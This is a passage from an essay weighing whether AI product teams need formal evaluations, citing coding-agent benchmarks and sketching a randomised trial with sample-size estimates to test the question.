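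Some evidence supports the point about the companies that train the models. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, credits progress in coding agents largely to progress in evaluation. He recalls that Devin was the first to reach 13 per cent on the SWE-bench programming benchmark, in 2024, and that scores passed 75 per cent within about two years. Coding agents now have demanding tests of their own. A talk at AI Engineer's 2026 European conference describes 89 tasks, some taking 30 to 40 minutes, for comparing agents such as Cline and Claude Code. But testing a model doesn't test the harness around it, where Claude Code's 2026 faults arose.

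Shankar's reply is less convincing, because it comes close to making the claim that everyone needs evaluation true by definition. If using a product every day counts as evaluation, nobody who cares about their product skips it. Daily use is better described as a long series of spot checks, since it has no fixed inputs and usually leaves no recorded result. Claude Code is then a real example of a product that did well at first without formal tests.

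Most teams can't copy it. Pan and colleagues found that coding was a rare case in which developers could check an agent's work quickly, by running the code. An insurance company may learn of its agent's mistake only after losing money or delaying a patient's approval. Developers also seldom use the products they build. As Steve points out, doctors don't try out a company's clinical software between patients. The shop's developers rarely return boots, and when the assistant quotes the wrong return deadline, it sounds as convincing to them as the right one.

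LangWatch sells evaluation tools, yet its *Are evals dead?* says that relying on users instead of evaluations can be a legitimate choice for some tasks. This claim is more persuasive than most vendor writing on the subject because it goes against the company's interest.

### A study that could settle it

None of the studies discussed here is a controlled comparison of how products fared with and without evaluation. A randomised trial could provide one. For example, a large investor could recruit 272 teams that were about to launch an AI product and give each team an engineer for one day a week for three months. In half the teams, the engineer would read traces with the team and build tests. In the other half, an equally good engineer would do whatever the team wanted. Both groups would get an engineer because any extra help might improve a product.

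A year later, people who didn't know which help each team had received would check whether the team's product was still in use and grade a random sample of the product's answers. If evaluation raised the share of products still in use from 20 to 35 per cent, a trial with 136 teams in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

The same trial could test the claim about diagnosis. After three months, each team would name the main cause of its product's bad answers, and outside experts would check this diagnosis by reading traces and replacing one part of the product at a time. If 30 per cent of teams identified the cause correctly without help on evaluation and 60 per cent did with it, about 40 teams in each group would be enough to detect the difference. One large company could probably run a trial of that size.

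The researchers would also record why the products with good tests closed. If most closed for lack of demand, better evaluation of their answers would not have saved them.

Some teams in the trial's comparison group would write tests anyway, which would make evaluation look less useful than it is. Companies might also refuse to withhold help they believed in from half of their teams. They could instead offer it to every team in a random order, and compare the teams that had already received it with those still waiting.
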